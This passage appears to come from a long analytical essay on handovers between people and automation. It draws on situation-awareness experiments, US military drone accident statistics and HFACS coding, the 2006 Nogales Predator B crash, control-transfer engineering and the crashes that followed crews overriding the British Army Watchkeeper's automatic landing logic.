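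*Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (2021) draws on an experiment that tested understanding more directly. Participants watched clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, filmed from the driver's position in an automated car travelling at 100 km/h on a three-lane road with five or six other vehicles. In 16 of the scenarios, one vehicle braked hard from the start of the clip. By the end it had stopped 19 to 22 metres ahead, less than a second away at that speed. Participants then chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, only brake, or not intervene. They also reconstructed the scene from memory, placing each vehicle and marking whether it was faster than their own car, slower, or the same speed.

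This method can show when someone is confident but wrong. In a similar task, 34 people judged the number of vehicles more accurately the longer they had watched. But counting tests only the first of Endsley's levels, and a participant can place every vehicle correctly without realising that one of them is about to pull out.

The German shuttle study has the fullest timings for remote assistants. After accepting a request, participants took an average of 29 to 54 seconds to resolve it, depending on the scenario and on what else they were doing. The puddle scenario took 33 seconds, though it required little more than looking and giving clearance. Participants therefore probably spent much of that time understanding the scene and finding the right controls, but the study did not time these separately. In some trials, they also had to compare each digit in a spoken stream with an earlier one.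 They took about 7 seconds longer to resolve a request when comparing each digit with the one two places back than when comparing it with the previous one. Neither version differed reliably from having no second task, so it is hard to say how much the distraction slowed participants.

Schrank and colleagues concluded from a questionnaire that their participants gained sufficient situation awareness. The score rises with how well people say they understood the situation and how much attention they say they had to spare, and falls with how demanding they say they found it. It doesn't measure whether their understanding was correct, so an operator who confidently mistook a deep flood for a puddle would score well.

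Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, came closer to measuring success. They gave 23 people 120 seconds to guide simulated vehicles through roadworks, using three methods. Each vehicle avoided collisions but otherwise followed its path without checking whether it led out of the roadworks, so a bad plan was the operator's responsibility. Participants resolved the fewest requests when they drew the path by dragging a mouse, and they preferred to choose among paths that the system offered. But an unresolved request does not necessarily mean that the operator misunderstood the roadworks, because someone who understands them can still draw too slowly. The experiment also left out network delay.

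Neither experiment shows how often an assistant is wrong after five seconds of looking compared with thirty, so we can't tell from them whether faster responses are less accurate. Mutzenich's (2022) doctoral thesis studied how long remote operators need to build situation awareness, on the premise that they will inevitably have less of it than someone in the vehicle. Even a good measure of awareness would only partly predict mistakes, since *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

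### A fresh pair of eyes

Someone who arrives late may also notice what others have missed. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the night crew did not realise the reactor was losing coolant through it. More than two hours later, a supervisor who had just arrived noticed that the temperature downstream of the valve was too high, and the crew closed a backup valve. The crew had been interpreting each new reading to fit a mistaken idea of the plant's condition, which the supervisor did not share.

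There is also good evidence that continuous monitoring works badly. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An assistant who connects only when a car signals for help avoids this problem and knows from the start that something needs attention.

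This is an advantage over someone who has been watching a quiet screen all morning, but not clearly over someone who has been driving, and the on-the-spot test compares the assistant with the driver. A driver has been making decisions throughout and so has the working storage that the screen-watcher and the newcomer both lack.

Remote assistants may also be less able to judge a situation independently than the newcomer at Three Mile Island, who knew the plant and could look at any instrument in the room. The German control desk displayed the video along with the vehicle's description of the problem and a suggested action, such as "Give Clearance". This saves time, but the operator sees the machine's interpretation before forming their own. The same thing happens when a software agent describes an action for its user to approve, and users who have approved many requests may stop looking beyond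 the description.

A newcomer should therefore help more when the evidence is in the current picture than when it depends on what happened earlier. They can recognise that an obstacle is only a reflection in a puddle. They are much less likely to know whether a van blocking the lane has parked or has only just stopped to let someone out. A driver who had followed the van down the street would know, and so might an assistant who could replay the previous 20 seconds.

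## 1994 to 2008: what military drone accident statistics show

Experiments on takeovers rarely end in a real accident. The US military is a good source of data on real accidents because it began flying drones in large numbers in the 1990s and crashed many of them. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) reports that up to late 2003, the Navy and Marine Corps had 334 mishaps per 100,000 flying hours with the Pioneer drone, the Army had 55 with the Hunter, and the Air Force had 32 with the Predator. The Air Force as a whole had slightly under two serious mishaps per 100,000 flying hours.

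Analysts disagreed about how often people were to blame. Nullmeyer and colleagues list estimates ranging from 17% to 68% of accidents. The lowest came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the highest from a team under Anthony Tvaryanas of the US Air Force. The analysts studied different sets of accidents, and they also defined human error differently.

### How investigators code an accident

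Many of these analysts used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed from James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In that model, an organisation's defences are slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are active failures, meaning the actions just before the accident. Others are latent failures, such as a badly planned roster, which may go unnoticed for a long time.

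HFACS sorts these failures into four tiers. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, describes a Predator crash that shows how they work. While one control station was handing the aircraft to another, the crew did the steps of a checklist out of order. This turned off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable, and it dived and crashed. An investigator might code the crash like this:

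| Tier | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Errors of skill, judgement or perception, and deliberate violations | Crew did the checklist out of order |
| Preconditions | Equipment, surroundings, teamwork, the crew's mental and physical state | Console did not protect critical commands |
| Supervision | Poor oversight, badly planned operations, known problems left alone | Nobody checked that crews had practised handovers |
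| Organisation | Purchasing, procedures, working climate | Air Force rushed the aircraft into service |

Only the first entry comes from the account of this crash. The supervision entry is invented, and the other two are criticisms Tvaryanas made of the Predator in general.

The tiers divide into about 20 categories, which divide further into detailed codes called nanocodes. One accident can receive many codes, and none of them has to be an operator error. Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004) coded 56 Army accidents for *Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*. They found human error in 18, but an unsafe act in only 11 of those. Williams objected that this kind of coding can show that bad decisions are common without showing which display or switch needs fixing.

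Tvaryanas's team applied HFACS to 221 mishaps from 1994 to 2003 across the services. *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) reports that they found human error in 60% of all the mishaps and 79% of the Air Force's. The 68% that Nullmeyer and colleagues quote comes from the same team, which presumably used a different rule for which human causes to include.

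Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, then used principal component analysis to find codes that tend to occur together. They examined 95 Predator events from 1997 to 2005 (54 mishaps and 41 near misses). Crew members contributed to 48 of them. The analysis produced four recurrent pathways, each linking one type of active failure to the latent failures behind it. Two of the pathways, covering 57% of the crew-related events, appeared to be failures to perceive the surroundings correctly. Perception is the first of Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

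This fits the idea that a remote view weakens awareness, but 48 events is a small sample for such a method, and the study had no comparison group of onboard pilots. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018) point out in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* that errors of skill, decision and perception rank in the same order in Predator and crewed aircraft accidents. At that level of detail, HFACS shows little that is specific to remote operation.

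### Landing by hand and landing automatically

Williams learned more by analyzing each type of aircraft separately. The Army's Hunter and the Navy's Pioneer needed an external pilot, who stood near the landing site and handled takeoff and landing with a controller like those used for model aircraft. Another pilot in a control station flew the rest of the flight. The Shadow and Global Hawk landed automatically.

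| Aircraft | Landing | Accidents | With human factors | Takeoff or landing errors among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | By hand, watching the aircraft | 239 | 68 (28%) | 53 |
| Hunter | By hand, watching the aircraft | 32 | 15 (47%) | 10 |
| Predator | By hand, through a forward camera | 12 | 8 (67%) | 1 |
| Shadow | Automatic | 24 | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| Global Hawk | Automatic | 3 | 1 (33%) | 0 |

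External pilots had difficulty when the aircraft flew towards them, because left and right on the controller were then reversed. A pilot on board would never face this, so the resulting crashes pass the on-the-spot test for an interaction error. They fail the system-alone test because neither aircraft could land itself.

Automatic landing eliminated these handling errors, although the Shadow's landing system itself failed in six of the 24 accidents. Most of the remaining human errors involved commands, settings and plans. In one case, a bad landing damaged a Shadow's antenna, so the aircraft did not receive its crew's command to stop the engine. The same control station then took over a second Shadow on approach. The station's software had received no acknowledgement of the old command, so it sent the command to the second aircraft, whose engine stopped, causing it to crash. The crew had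 skipped checklist items, and their display did not clearly show that the command was still active.

This accident very probably passes both tests. The second Shadow was already coming in to land, and a competent person handling only that aircraft would have had no reason to stop its engine. The Nogales crash in 2006 also followed a transfer of control.

The Global Hawk accident began weeks before the flight, when a software bug put a taxi speed of 155 knots into the mission plan. Global Hawk crews did little flying, but writing and checking a plan took three to five weeks. The aircraft diverted to another airport because of a temperature problem, and the crew, unaware of the bug, told it to taxi. It accelerated until it could not make a turn, then ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. A pilot in the cockpit would surely have braked, but the software introduced the dangerous speed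 and the people involved failed to catch it.

Predator pilots landed the aircraft by hand, yet six of its eight human-factors accidents involved procedural errors, so it doesn't fit a simple division between hand-flown and automatic aircraft. One reason may be that Williams had only Class A mishaps for the Air Force, which at the time meant at least $1 million of damage or a death. The Pioneer records also included cheaper accidents, so they would have included more bad landings.

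Williams concluded that most of the other human errors were specific to one aircraft's controls and displays. Taranto tested this idea by comparing the Predator and the larger Reaper, which are flown from the same type of control station. In 88 human-error mishaps from 2006 to 2011, only organisational climate helped to distinguish the two aircraft. This suggests that the errors depend more on the station than on the aircraft, though finding no other difference in 88 cases is not strong evidence that none exists.

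### Shadow accidents after 2010

Later Army records show the same kinds of error on the Shadow. *Review of U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accident Reports* (Feltman, Curry and Kelley, 2018) covers 288 drone accidents from fiscal years 2011 to 2015. The reports attributed 69 of them (24%) to human error, and 50 of the 69 involved the Shadow. The human-error accidents included 39 that fitted no common theme. Of the other 30, 13 came from poor planning and poor awareness of the aircraft's position, ten from maintenance errors and seven from fuelling errors. The 13 often ended with a working aircraft flying into the ground, and many of the crews had not left enough height above the mountains of Afghanistan. Investigators suspected or confirmed a leadership failure in 35 of the 69.

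Automatic landing did not make human error rare. The Shadow had 1.19 human-error accidents per 10,000 flying hours, compared with 1.28 for the Hunter, although the Hunter's figure is based on only seven accidents. Crews can also override an automatic landing system, as British Army Watchkeeper crews later did.

*Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021) reports that the share of Shadow mishaps due to human error then rose from 17% in fiscal years 2016 to 2018 to 40% in 2019 to 2021. One crew did not load terrain data into the control station, and their aircraft flew into the ground. Another launched in the wrong flight mode, and the aircraft pitched down right after takeoff. A third crew did not load the settings for a lost data link or point an antenna correctly, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and ditched. A drone's fallback state may therefore depend on settings a person must enter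 before the flight.

Between fiscal years 2017 and 2021, the Shadow's annual flying hours fell by about 60%, while its rate of Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled. If the overall mishap rate doubled between Koch's two three-year periods, human-error mishaps per hour rose almost fivefold (2 × 40/17) and all others by about 45% (2 × 60/83). Koch blames weak supervision and crews who did not follow checklists. Lack of practice could also have contributed, since Bainbridge argues that skills fade without use, but these figures can't separate its effect from the effects of the causes Koch names.

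### Did Predator crews get worse?

A rise in the share of accidents attributed to people doesn't always mean that they are making more errors. The best-known example is the Predator. A study by Nullmeyer and colleagues attributes nine of the drone's 15 worst crashes from 1997 to 2003 to equipment and six to operators. Of the 15 worst from 2004 to 2006, it attributes 12 to operators, two to maintenance staff and one to equipment. Flight International, a trade magazine, summarised the study and attributed 12 of the later crashes to human factors, but it reported that mechanical faults caused 12 of the earlier ones, rather than nine.

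Over the same years, the overall rate fell by more than half:

| | 1997–2003 | 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A mishaps | 15 | 15 |
| Attributed to operators | 6 (40%) | 12 (80%) |
| All Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours | 23 | just under 11 |
| Operator-error mishaps per 100,000 hours | 9.2 | just under 9 |
| Other mishaps per 100,000 hours | 13.8 | about 2 |

The operators' share of accidents doubled, mostly because equipment improved, while their errors per flying hour hardly changed. Crews may have done well to hold that rate steady, because they were becoming less experienced. Early pilots had typically completed at least two tours on other aircraft, while the average later pilot had completed one. At least half of the new sensor operators came straight from basic training.

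This conclusion depends heavily on how the early crashes are counted. If only three were human error, as the magazine's version implies, the operator-error rate almost doubled, from 4.6 to just under 9. The early reports don't always separate operator error from equipment problems. For four of the six mishaps attributed to operators, they also list a badly designed interface as a cause, so 13 of the 15 mishaps involved equipment in some way.

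The trend did not continue. The Air Force refocused its crew training at the end of 2006. *Training Interventions to Reduce Air Force Predator Mishaps* (Nullmeyer and Montijo, 2009) found that operator-error mishaps fell in the next two years, even though total mishaps rose. The training may have caused the fall, but some improvement was likely anyway because the preceding period was unusually bad. Jaussi and Hoffmann cite a 2013 analysis by Giese, Carr and Chahl that found human error in 42% of 52 serious Predator and Reaper mishaps from 2004 to 2012, about half the share for 2004 to 2006 alone.

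Percentages can also mislead in comparisons between aircraft. Human factors appeared in 28% of Pioneer accidents and 67% of Predator accidents. Combining these shares with the mishap rates to 2003 gives about 95 human-factors mishaps per 100,000 hours for the Pioneer and 21 for the Predator. The two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same accidents, but the gap is wide enough to show that an aircraft with a smaller share of human-factors accidents could still have more of them per flight hour.

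### What the codes leave out

Because coders often disagree, Taranto had two more people independently code a sample of the mishaps and compared their codes with the original investigators'. Taranto measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance: κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each apply a code to 10% of accidents at random, they will agree 82% of the time, mostly because both leave the code out. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44. Taranto found moderate to good agreement on the broad tiers and categories, but did not analyse the nanocodes because agreement on them has historically been poor.

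Oncu and Yildiz (2014), in *An analysis of human causal factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) accidents*, also concluded that different people can interpret the same findings differently. They counted 287 causal factors in 68 accidents and classed 65% of those factors as human. Accidents averaged about four factors each, so nearly every accident could have had at least one human factor.

Human factors also include much more than interaction errors. At least 17 of the 69 human-error accidents in the later Army records came from maintenance or fuelling, which can go wrong on any aircraft. Williams describes a Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone whose altimeter read 2 feet while it hovered at 500, because ground staff had damaged its antennas. When it received the command to land, it descended 2 feet, registered a landing and shut off its engine. The investigation attributed the crash to human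 error because of the damaged antennas. That classification doesn't show that a reasonable command set off the shutdown, which is the relevant part for remote operation.

Accident files also leave out the crashes that operators prevented. For *Training Interventions to Reduce Predator Crew Errors*, Montijo, Kaiser and colleagues (2010) consulted experienced operators, partly because, they note, crews' skills contributed to thousands of successful Predator flights. Without a count of prevented crashes, nobody can calculate how often an operator's intervention is wrong, or whether interventions do more good than harm.

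In the earlier invented example, the operator's help reduced the errors from 100 to 50. An investigator who coded those 50 would find that the operator had given a wrong answer in 30 of them, or 60%, the same share that Tvaryanas's team found in real mishaps. The investigator would have no record of the 72 errors that the operator prevented.

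## 2006: the Nogales crash and the transfer of control

Shortly before 4 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection owned the drone, and an employee of its manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it along the Mexican border. The NTSB had never investigated an unmanned aircraft accident. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, describes how a transfer of control between two consoles in the same room stopped a working engine.

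### One lever with two functions

The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent worked the aircraft's camera from the second. Both had a condition lever, whose function depended on what the console was controlling:

| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
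| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, a position that would stop the engine if the second console took over flying the aircraft.

The pilot started a two-hour shift at 3 a.m. Soon afterwards, a screen on the first console went blank, then came back with its data frozen. He decided to switch to the second console, as the system allowed, and the agent left the room.

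The five-item checklist for switching consoles required the pilot to confirm that the stability system was on and the ignition was hot, then match three levers to their positions on the first console. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), he did not use the checklist; he checked the stability system and the ignition but did not match the levers because he was in a "hurry". The condition lever was still in the middle, so the fuel valve closed when control passed to the second console.

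This was an odd mode error because nobody moved the lever. Its position had been a harmless camera setting, but after the transfer the same position was a command to stop the engine.

### Two minutes to find the fault

The station recorded what happened next:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | Condition lever is in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | Engine-out warning appears on the lower display |
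| 03:33:15 | Camera picture disappears |
| 03:33:48 | Speed warning appears; the nose pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | Aircraft begins a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | Station loses all data and video from the aircraft |
| About 03:50 | Aircraft hits the ground |

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display did not show engine data because a camera operator has no use for it. The lower display showed the engine-out warning four seconds after the transfer, but mixed it with other highlighted warnings in no order of priority. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician in the room thought it meant the aircraft had lost its satellite link.

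The pilot wrongly concluded that the second console had frozen too. The NTSB thought he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly. But his mistake was understandable. The consoles had frozen 16 times since mid-December, about once every eight days, including twice just before this flight took off. The technician had dealt with the latest freeze by swapping the main processor cards between the consoles. Werfelman (2007), in *Reining in the UAs*, reports that the technician did this instead of replacing a card because the agency had bought very few spare parts. The swap may have moved the fault to the backup console.

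The pilot phoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar nearby. When the instructor arrived, he saw the controls and said they were in the wrong positions. Like the supervisor at Three Mile Island, he had not spent the previous few minutes building a mistaken explanation. By then the aircraft was too low for the station to reach it by radio.

### A fallback state that needed an engine

Before the instructor arrived, the technician had advised sending the aircraft into its lost-link procedure, the fallback for a broken connection. He switched off the ground transmitter to trigger it. The aircraft would normally have climbed at full power and then flown a preset loop until someone restored contact. Instead, it followed the route without engine power and glided into the ground.

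Switching off the transmitter also cut the connection through which someone could have reopened the fuel valve. The aircraft had a backup satellite link, but it was now running on batteries and had turned the link off to save power. It had also turned off its transponder, which reports its identity and altitude to air traffic controllers. It then descended out of its reserved airspace, and controllers could not tell how high it was.

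Recovery was harder still because the automatic ignition worked only when the satellite link was running, and the aircraft turned that link off to save power if the engine stopped. Even a working ignition would not have been enough to restart the engine at Nogales, because the software could not reopen the fuel valve on its own.

The fallback settings were out of date as well. The pilot who prepared the flight had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, although the aircraft was operating at about 15,000 feet. Even if the engine had been running, the aircraft could have descended out of its reserved airspace while following its instructions correctly.

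### Applying the two tests

The crash probably passes the system-alone test. The autopilot was holding altitude, speed and heading before the aircraft lost contact. If the pilot had left the controls alone, the engine would very likely have kept running, and the aircraft would have flown its lost-link route under power if the link had then failed. It could not land itself, so the crash passes only if someone would have regained control before the fuel ran out. That seems likely because a second, mobile control station was running throughout the flight.

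The Nogales crash passes the on-the-spot test more clearly. Concannon and Worrells point out in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that the left and right controls in a crewed cockpit do the same job. A competent pilot on board would not have had to take over from a camera console, and would have heard and felt the engine stop.

The console freeze was a machine failure, but the engine stopped because of how the pilot responded to the freeze and how the second console worked.

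### The checklist or the console?

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the pilot failed to use the checklist, and no instructor was in the control station. It listed the repeated freezes, poor maintenance and weak oversight by the border agency as contributing factors.

The instructor's absence mattered because the pilot was not fully qualified. He had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours but the Predator B for only 27, and the Predator A has no condition lever. His training record shows he had not completed five events, including handovers on the ground and in the air. The border agency had approved him verbally, on condition that an instructor was physically present.

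Carrigan, Long and colleagues reanalysed the accident using HFACS in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*. They treated the crew's mistakes as likely results of faulty design and poor management, and recommended a warning and a lockout to prevent transfer when the controls don't match. Johnson and Shea charted each event with the conditions that made it more likely in *The Hidden Human Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2008). They blamed a culture of working around faults, and suggested that an independent regulator might have been stricter than an agency that oversaw its own flights.

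Carrigan and colleagues also say that the NTSB missed many organisational causes. This is unfair, because the NTSB's letter did criticise the agency's maintenance, training and oversight, and pointed out that it had never required General Atomics to carry out a full safety assessment. The letter's first recommendation was to modify the system so that nobody could shut down the engine inadvertently. The NTSB and its critics therefore agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about which to call the probable cause.

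An earlier incident suggests that the design deserved more of the blame. In July 2004, the crew of a Coast Guard-operated Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, switched consoles because one had malfunctioned. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) reports that the aircraft went into its lost-link mode during the switch, and that its engine stopped as the second console came online. Witness accounts suggested that a fuel control on the second console was in the wrong position. The pilot used a checklist to restart the engine and climbed back to the original altitude.

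Two crews had therefore shut down an engine in a similar way within two years, which is hard to explain by one pilot's carelessness. But the 2004 crew used a checklist to recover, so the NTSB was right that procedure mattered. Nobody can calculate how often pilots made this mistake, because the published figures do not show how many of the 16 freezes led to a transfer in flight.

### What changed afterwards

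A design change proposed after the crash would block a transfer while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. The NTSB could not assess this change in its October 2007 letter because the agency and General Atomics had not released the details.

According to Concannon and Worrells, General Atomics later changed its software and hardware to eliminate inadvertent shutdowns. In their 2012 survey, 34 of 39 crew members agreed that their aircraft had measures to prevent them. This is weak evidence that the measures worked, because the survey recorded what crews believed and Concannon worked for General Atomics. Fewer crew members, 24 of the 39, agreed that the station had adequate audible warnings, and 21 disagreed that its controls reflected modern human-factors engineering.

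Blocking a transfer also delays the pilot in regaining control. At Nogales the delay would probably have done little harm, because the autopilot was holding the aircraft steady and the pilot needed only a few seconds to move the levers. During a hand-flown landing, the same delay could cause a crash. If the block compares the new console's settings with those of a frozen console, it may be using old data, so it would be safer to compare the new console's command with the actual position of the aircraft's fuel valve.

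### Matching before switching

Control engineers dealt with a similar problem in factories, where an automatic controller often takes over from a person adjusting a valve by hand. Suppose an operator has set a heating valve to 60% open while the controller, running in the background, has calculated that it should be 20% open. If the controller takes over, the valve jumps to 20%, and the temperature may swing before it settles.

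Bumpless transfer avoids the jump by making the incoming controller match the outgoing one before the switch. *04.03 PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a set of course notes, describes a method in which the controller receives the valve's actual setting as a "tracking" input and keeps its output equal to that setting. When the controller takes over, it starts at 60% and adjusts from there.

At Nogales, the checklist required the pilot to do this matching by hand. In a report dated April 2006, the month of the crash, Williams proposed a link between control stations that would automatically make all the receiving station's settings match the sender's. An ordinary lever can't move itself, so a console with levers would need either motors or software that ignored each lever until the pilot had moved it into the matching position.

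In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs describes another incident that matching the two stations' settings would have prevented. During ground checks, one station had the engine idling and the parking brake on. The receiving station was set to 80% power with the brake off, so when control passed to it, the engine revved up and the aircraft jumped its chocks.

Matching settings between stations has limits, though, because it also copies mistakes. Before one flight of the Army's Hunter, a maintenance worker turned off the autopilot and forgot to turn it back on. The external pilot flew the takeoff by hand and did not need the autopilot or notice it was off. The pilot who took over from inside the control station assumed it was working, failed to see the aircraft descending, and could not prevent a crash. Copying every setting would still have left the autopilot off, so the second pilot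 also needed to know that it was off.

Some factory controllers have a related problem. On *ISA Interchange*, a blog for automation engineers, Brian Hrankowsky describes a common form of bumpless transfer in which a controller returning to automatic avoids a jump by replacing its original target with the current measurement. If someone has temporarily heated a tank to 70°C instead of the usual 60°C, the controller will hold it at 70°C when it takes over.

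A transfer can also give someone a reason to look for old mistakes. One drone crew told Hobbs's team that they had gone so long without updating a lost-link route during a flight that it would have taken the aircraft through terrain. The aircraft never lost its link, and the error was found when the next crew took over. Copying the route automatically would have passed on the error unless the new crew still reviewed it.

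Hobbs distinguishes between transfers in which control passes instantly, those in which both stations can briefly command the aircraft, and those with a gap when neither can. An overlap risks conflicting commands, while a gap leaves the aircraft without a pilot for several seconds or longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration said in 2013 that it would not accept a gap in future civil operations.

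### Two stable controllers, one unstable system

Even if every transfer is smooth, repeated switching can cause a problem. Suppose *x* and *y* measure how far a machine is from its target in two respects, so that it is on target when both are zero. Two controllers can each update these numbers once per step:

- Controller 1 changes *x* to 0.5*x* + 2*y*, and *y* to 0.5*y*.
- Controller 2 changes *x* to 0.5*x*, and *y* to 2*x* + 0.5*y*.

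In matrix form, they are *A*₁ = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and *A*₂ = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. Either one, used alone, eventually reduces any deviation to zero, because both of its eigenvalues are 0.5. But alternating between them makes the deviation grow:

| Step | Controller 1 only (*x*, *y*) | Alternating, starting with controller 1 (*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5 |
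| 2 | 2.25, 0.25 | 1.25, 5.25 |
| 3 | 1.63, 0.13 | 11.1, 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.06, 0.06 | 5.6, 23.6 |
| 5 | 0.66, 0.03 | 49.9, 11.8 |
| 6 | 0.39, 0.02 | 25.0, 105.7 |

Controller 1 halves *y* but adds twice *y*'s old value to *x*. If it stayed in control, it would then bring *x* down too, but controller 2 takes over while *x* is still large and adds twice *x*'s value to *y*. Each controller keeps interrupting the other before it can finish its correction.

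One full cycle multiplies the deviation by the matrix *A*₂*A*₁ = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]]. Its larger eigenvalue is (4.5 + √20)/2, so the deviation soon grows by a factor of about 4.5 per cycle. Bumpless transfer would not help, because each controller already starts from the exact values of *x* and *y* at which the other stopped.

Switching less often helps. If each controller runs for four steps before switching, the deviation still grows by just under 1% per cycle. With five steps each, every cycle shrinks it to about 39% of its previous size. Engineers call the minimum time between switches the dwell time. Daniel Liberzon's textbook *Switching in Systems and Control* (2003) covers both the instability and this remedy.

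This example is only an analogy for people and machines sharing control, because its controllers follow fixed rules, while people change what they do when they notice something going wrong. It also doesn't model the Nogales crash, which involved a single bad transfer. But it shows that testing an operator and an autopilot separately can't establish that alternating between them is safe. The same applies to a user who repeatedly takes over from a software agent and hands the work back. Tests of shared control therefore need to include repeated transfers, some made before the previous controller has finished its correction.

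## 2014 to 2018: crews overriding Watchkeeper's automatic landings

The crew of the British Army's Watchkeeper drone send commands from a 20-foot container, and an onboard computer moves the control surfaces from take-off to landing. This avoids the hand-flown landings that caused many accidents with the Hunter and Pioneer drones. But the crew can override the conditions that would make the computer abandon a landing, and two Watchkeepers crashed after crews did so, in October 2014 and November 2015. A third crashed in June 2018 after its pilot stopped the engine.

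### How the computer recognises the ground

The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the official report on the 2015 crash, explains the landing logic. A landing begins at the "connect point", which was about 110 m above the ground on that flight. The aircraft lowers its flaps, switches on two laser altimeters, and descends along a 3-degree slope. At 7 m it halves the slope. At 1 m the computer opens a "ground touch identification window", a short period in which it checks for signs that the wheels have touched the runway.

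Watchkeeper's computer infers touchdown from the aircraft's motion. The aircraft's predecessor had mechanical switches on its main wheels, but some of them failed, and Watchkeeper had to use rough landing strips that might damage them. The designers therefore relied on software. When the main wheels hit the runway, they jolt the aircraft upwards, and the nose then drops as the front wheel comes down. The computer subtracts the pitch rate (in degrees per second, negative when the nose is falling) from a measure of vertical acceleration (in m/s²), and registers a touch if the result stays above 7 for a tenth of a second.

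A sharp enough dip of the nose can satisfy this check in mid-air. If the nose falls at 12 degrees per second and the acceleration is −4, the result is −4 − (−12) = 8, even though the acceleration is in the wrong direction for a touchdown.

After the computer registers a touch, it checks for a bounce. Once any bounce has ended, it sets its status to "on ground" and lowers the nose to press the front wheel onto the runway for steering. If the aircraft doesn't reach the rolling stage within 2.8 seconds of the altimeter readings that open the window, the computer aborts the landing, and the aircraft climbs away to try again.

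The report lists 21 causes of an abort. Crews can suppress 12 of them in advance with overrides for specific faults. "Master override" suppresses every cause except the crew's own abort command. The causes it suppresses include several with no specific override, such as the 2.8-second limit. Thales, the main contractor, recommended master override for cases where a second attempt might put lives at greater risk.

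### WK031: a wet runway

The first aircraft, WK031, was returning to West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014 with thunderstorms forecast. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reports that its civilian crew distrusted the laser altimeters over a wet runway and expected the computer to abort the landing if the height readings differed. They selected the override for that specific problem, which was enough to address their concern, but also selected master override.

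Master override also changed when the computer started checking for the ground. If the computer detected a problem with the laser altimeters late in the approach, it started at 20 m instead of 1 m. This was because, without the lasers, the aircraft might have to rely on a GPS height that was several metres out, and could touch down before the computer's height reading fell to 1 m. But at a normal rate of descent, the check started roughly 15 seconds early.

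Turbulence then moved WK031 in a way that resembled a touchdown. The computer registered a landing and pushed the nose down while the aircraft was still 3 to 5 m in the air. It also indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed, and they learned of the crash from a call on the tower's radio frequency.

The crew were right to doubt the altimeters, which did give false readings during the approach. But in dealing with that fault, they also removed a protection against false touchdowns. The crash very probably meets both tests for an interaction error. With the time limit in force, a window that opened at 20 m would have led to an abort well before the aircraft reached 7 m, and a pilot on board would have known that the aircraft was still flying.

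### WK006: three approaches in fog

On 2 November 2015, WK006 returned to Boscombe Down in Wiltshire with cloud below 30 m and visibility of 200 m. The ground radar that normally guides a landing was out of order, so the aircraft used GPS. Cloud beneath the aircraft can reflect its lasers and look like the ground, so the written procedure for low cloud was to override ground-proximity warnings, and the crew followed it.

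This override suppressed the false warning, as intended. But the computer also used the laser readings to determine when to start checking for touchdown. At the connect point, both altimeters read less than 1 m, so the window for detecting touchdown opened while the aircraft was still more than 100 m up.

On the first approach, the computer detected no touchdown within the 2.8-second limit and aborted. On the second, the aircraft dipped its nose to reach the 3-degree slope, and the computer registered a touchdown followed by a bounce. The time limit expired and the computer aborted again. The limit had twice prevented the computer from acting on a false reading, but the crew saw only a "land status timeout" caution and, briefly, the words "air jump". They selected master override less than three minutes after the second abort.

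| Seconds before impact | Height (m) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 110 | Altimeters read 0.34 m and 0.94 m; window opens |
| 61 | Over 100 | Computer registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
| 59 | About 100 | Time limit expires; override suppresses the abort |
| 58 | 99 | Status changes to "on ground" and stays there |
| 22 | 41 | Computer detects an altimeter fault; override suppresses an abort |
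| 1.5 | 7 | Tail surfaces push the nose down |
| 0 | 0 | Aircraft hits the runway at a 35-degree angle |

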